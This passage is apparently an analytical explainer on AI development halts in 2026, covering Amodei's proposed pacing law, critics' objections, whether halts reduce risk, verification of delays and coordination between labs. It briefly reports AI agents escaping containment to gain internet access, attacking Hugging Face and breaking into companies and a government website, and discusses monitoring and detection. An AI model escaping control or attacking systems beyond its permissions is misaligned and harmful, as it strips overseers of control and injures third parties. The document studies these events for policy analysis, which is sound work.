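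His November essay goes further by proposing that regulators be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial release, if the risk is unacceptable. Mathur lists its five principles as risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of development. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The law would also bar a developer from passing certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

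The essay's speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help with research on its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

The effect of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 48 days, the gap between two of Anthropic's releases last autumn. Without a wait, the newest model available for capabilities research is never more than 48 days old. With a 60-day wait, it is between 60 and 108 days old, and with a 90-day wait, between 90 and 138. With either wait, researchers work one or two models behind the latest.

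The wait could slow progress noticeably. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from AI doing AI research. Researchers would keep using older models during the wait, so AI would still contribute, but each increase in its contribution would come later. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without stopping it.

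He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If following the law protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have little reason to halt for a danger the law did not cover.

### Objections to a legal power to halt

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never addressed how to align the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can stop any training run could use that power to punish companies the government dislikes or favour those it likes. It could also make mistakes. In June, officials forced Fable 5 offline over a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers almost nothing new.

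But the June case also shows that American officials can already force a model offline, and that they used this power without any agreed test of how serious a danger must be to justify it. A law could improve on that by requiring the agency to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and defend its order in court. These limits would make abuse harder, but they would slow a justified halt. The law could let the agency order a short halt at once, then require it to justify any extension.

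Le Pogam also complains that large companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Many compliance costs are about the same for any developer of a frontier model. If they came to $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.14% of its annual revenue of around $35 billion, while a challenger with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%. Exempting smaller models would protect most start-ups, but not the few trying to catch up with the leaders, which threaten incumbents most. Public funding for the required tests would reduce the problem. In a related argument, Mark Zuckerberg has said that developers should police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

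Zvi, who supports much of the proposal, doubts that it would stop much in practice. The leading companies already test their models and bring in outside testers. He worries that a developer determined to evade the law could write a risk report that met every requirement and revealed little. His objection applies less to the power to block training if the regulator relies on its own tests and evaluators as well as the company's report.

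An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He puts that lead at six to twelve months, so a single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of it. The repeated waits in his proposal might use up less than that, because research would continue during each one, or more, as the delays accumulated.

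Some critics want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A permanent ban would need no restart condition, but its trigger would have to be very good, because officials would have to decide that a model was going to be too powerful to control before anyone had finished training it. Most of today's tests measure only what an existing model can do.

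## Do one company's halts reduce risk, and can outsiders check them?

Amodei's proposed law is based on the assumption that stopping a company in time makes AI safer. The effect of the 2026 halts on safety depends on whether the company used the time to fix the problem, whether the fix lasted, and whether total risk fell once rivals had responded. Even if a company thoroughly repairs its own systems, the world may be no safer if a more careless rival overtakes it in the meantime.

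### Repairs, and another escape in September

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have used their halts to make repairs. OpenAI isolated its training environments better and monitored more of its work, while Anthropic repaired faulty RL environments and tightened its rules for outside testers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The corrected versions of the compression tool Brotli are one of the few publicly visible results.

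It is less clear that the fixes lasted. OpenAI described its stronger defences on 18 August, and 33 days later a research model gained limited access to the internet, which better isolation should have prevented. OpenAI's testing agents found flaws during the halt that followed. Some of these had probably been there when work restarted in August, so the checks before that restart were not thorough enough.

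Detection improved much more than containment. In July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI shut down the service that let models run code. In September, its monitors flagged the model's internet access within minutes. A repair that shortens an escape from days to minutes can prevent most of the harm, even if it doesn't prevent the escape.

Another possible recurrence is harder to assess. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a 28 September report by Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, about agents that had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company.

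Anthropic's results were mixed too. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30% with newer models.

### Why a few incidents prove little

OpenAI's September escape cannot by itself establish that the August repairs failed. If serious escapes had been happening at random about once every 60 days and the repairs halved that rate, the chance of at least one escape in the next 33 days would fall from 42% to 24%. An observer who thought it equally likely that the repairs had halved the rate or had no effect should lower the probability that they halved it from 50% to about 36% after learning that an escape had occurred.

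A longer record would add evidence only slowly. If a company had 12 escapes in the two years before its repairs and six in the two years after them, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 12% of the time. AI models also change so much in four years that the two periods would hardly be comparable.

Companies usually halt after something has gone badly wrong, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without a halt. They also make many changes at once, so even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the halt. OpenAI, for example, could perhaps have rebuilt its monitoring while training continued, though more slowly and at greater risk.

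The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and how much it discloses. Anthropic found the January attack by Opus 4.6 only in August, after searching its old transcripts. According to KTVU, Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Over the summer, anyone comparing companies that had halted with those that had not would have wrongly counted Google as having had no incidents.

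Repeated tests are more informative than incident counts because researchers can put an old and a new model in the same situation hundreds of times. The fall from 80% to 30% that Anthropic reported comes from this kind of test. But the company designed the test and chose which results to publish, and the comparison is between different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of a halt.

### Does a halt hand the lead to someone worse?

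The usual objection to halting alone is that less careful developers will carry on and take the lead. Suppose one of two companies will be the first to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The careful company has a 60% chance of being first, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Its rival has a 40% chance of being first, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2%, or 1.4%.

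| What the halt does | Careful company first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 60% | 1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Makes its model safer but costs much of its lead | 50% | 0.8% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Makes its model safer and costs little of its lead | 58% | 0.8% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Also leads the rival to improve its safeguards | 58% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

In this example, losing ten percentage points of the lead cancels all the benefit of the halt. The objection is therefore serious, but only if the rival is much less careful and the company loses much of its lead by halting.

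Every developer has reason to think it is the careful one. When OpenAI halted RL in the summer, its closest rival was Anthropic, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described as traditionally the more publicly cautious of the two. OpenAI therefore had little basis for arguing that the halt would give the lead to a more reckless company.

The objection also hardly applies to harm that a company's systems are already causing. If OpenAI had stopped its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, no rival's agents would have attacked it instead. A race matters most for dangers that depend on who builds the most powerful model first.

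### Six weeks at twice the speed

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead he thinks America has over China. Anthropic would lose less if it made up some of the time through its smaller experiments.

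Its competitors released new models that autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

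Anthropic's hold did not cause any of these releases, because the models must have been in training before it began. If Anthropic loses its lead because of the hold, that will become clear only when its next model comes out and customers can compare it with what rivals are selling by then.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, internal data on training and compute, and results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

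Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains how METR reached this conclusion. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the change to AI use in research, but called that share very uncertain. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

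METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

At METR's range of speeds, six weeks of work in late 2026 would equal about eight to 18 weeks at the earlier pace. But the speed-up came in a year when Anthropic froze its RL environments for about a month, moved engineers to security and paused some training. Anthropic might have moved faster without these interruptions, but it still accelerated. This suggests that a developer can halt parts of its work for weeks without falling far behind, and that such halts do little to slow AI as a whole.

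Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the November hold is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research would do more. Lifland projects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

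These estimates depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed. If they are roughly right, a delay of two or three days gives rivals very little, so there is less reason to fear losing the race. Such a short delay also weakens the case for the hold. The hold could still reduce risk, even if it barely slows progress, by helping to protect the new model's weights from theft.

Lifland's larger objection is that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown needs an international agreement. He would have American companies pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a general pause because he worries about authoritarian states, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes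 that companies can build it safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Can a halt change what rivals do?

Amodei answers the argument about rivals with what he calls a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

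This is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious reason to believe it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they think the company will like, which would exaggerate how much the practice matters to recruits. He also objected that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence while trying to raise standards. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He thinks leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

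There is some evidence that halts affect whether staff stay. When OpenAI announced its August halt, several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. Nobody can observe how many would have left. But if a halt keeps even a few senior researchers, their work could make up for some of the lost time.

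The evidence that rivals copy halts is weaker. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators, but not the November hold. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Their statement set no numerical threshold or timeline, according to Tech Trenches.

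A halt may be easier to copy if it sets a standard that others can meet in their own time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued on X that pacing means taking long enough to reach a reasonable standard of safety and does not require a fixed delay. A rival that already meets the standard could follow the same rule without stopping.

### A safety delay or a failed run?

When a developer's next model does not appear, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer is waiting for better security, waiting for late chips or starting again after a training run went wrong. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic will also decide when its security and alignment work is good enough. The same was true of OpenAI in August, when online commenters quoted by 刘 asked how outsiders could verify that it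 had finished strengthening its defences.

A company that is late for ordinary reasons can benefit from blaming safety. Suppose 100 companies each delay a training run by six weeks, 20 for safety and 80 for other reasons. All 20 cite safety, and so do a quarter of the other 80. Half of the safety claims are then false, so an outsider should give each one a 50% chance of being true. If the risk of being caught cuts the share of those 80 companies that cite safety from a quarter to a twentieth, that chance rises to 83%.

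Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement to investors could expose it to lawsuits. Tech Trenches, though very sceptical of the company, concluded for this reason that Anthropic really had delayed something. The disclosure makes it much less likely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it cannot show that the time was well spent.

Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's warnings about AI are marketing because they repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, although it admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. The November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, but this is weak evidence because the company had so many such events that autumn. Of the 80 days from Amodei's first pacing essay to his second, 69 (about 86%) were within 11 days of the release of Opus 5.5, the publication of the prospectus,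 the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, or the stock listing.

Anthropic's lobbying is a better reason for doubt. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for much broader powers. He may have changed his mind, but the difference is a reason to judge Anthropic by what it does.

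### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, from $91.88 to $106.45. The rise is poor evidence that the announcement worked as marketing or that investors reward caution.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the price had risen about 11% on the previous trading day and another 3% or more before the market opened on Monday. An analyst had also predicted strong growth in Anthropic's revenue. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* counted the revenue forecast and the MSCI purchases as good news for the shares, and the training delay as bad news.

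The price was swinging widely anyway. The shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the end of that week, before the essay came out, they had risen 24% from the low. No one can simply subtract a standard gain for joining an index either, since SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

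Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so much of the announcement was not new to them. Even a rise in the share price that the essay had clearly caused would reflect what shareholders expected to earn. It would reveal little about whether the hold made anyone safer, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### Making a halt checkable

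A developer could solve part of the problem by giving its training dates to an outside evaluator before any delay arises. If it did not want anyone else to see them, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the document. Altering the plan would change the code, so when the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check it against the published code. A dishonest company could publish codes for several plans and later reveal only the most convenient plan, so an evaluator would need to confirm that the company had published only one code.

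The company should also publish its conditions for restarting, and they should be specific enough that it could clearly fail to meet them. Almost any outcome could meet a condition like "satisfied with our progress", so a better one would be, for example, "outside testers spend two weeks trying to reach the weights and do not succeed". If the company relaxes a condition, it can explain why, and readers can judge the explanation. Some details would have to stay private because they would help attackers, but the company could usually publish the pass mark.

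Compute records can show whether a training run was actually delayed. A frontier pretraining run occupies a very large number of processors for weeks, and the software that assigns work to them records what each one is doing. An evaluator could compare these records with electricity use and cloud bills to check that the run had not moved elsewhere. The same records could show whether anyone broke the 14-day rule by using a new model for forbidden research. Tech Trenches noted that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking those 14 days or keeping a log.

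None of these records would show why a run was delayed. To find out, an outside reviewer would need to read the internal messages from before the decision, interview the engineers and check whether the data and machines were ready on the original date. If they were not, the company should not describe the whole delay as a safety measure.

METR's study suggests that Anthropic could allow such a review, though the company's heavy redactions show the limits of what reviewers could publish. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Reviewers of a halt could publish much more of their findings, because a start date and a list of passed tests would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

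Outside access to a private Anthropic report has already corrected an impression left by the public version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company could round in its own favour in the same way when deciding whether it has met its restart conditions.

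### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Rivals find it about as hard as the public does to check a halt, which makes it harder for them to slow down together. In July 2026 the companies tried to coordinate through a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Axios reported that all the frontier developers signed it.

Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 10 if both slow down and 4 if neither does. A company that slows down alone gets 0, and one that carries on while the other slows gets 7. Each would then prefer to slow down if it thinks the other is more than 4/7 (about 57%) likely to do so. A joint letter could help by raising that estimate. But if carrying on alone is worth 12 instead of 7, each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so a letter that nobody can enforce would not change either company's decision.

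It is hard to know which of these cases is closer to the truth. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. A clear answer would help, because if a leader would refuse even then, rivals' promises to pause would not resolve his objections.

The letter did not lead the companies to act together that summer. On 14 August, Anthropic said that if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, it would not need to pause its most capable models. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week halt. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) then reported that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks. Each company disclosed its halt only after resuming much of the paused work. If they had announced their halts at the start, and an evaluator had confirmed them, each would have had better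 grounds to expect restraint from the other.
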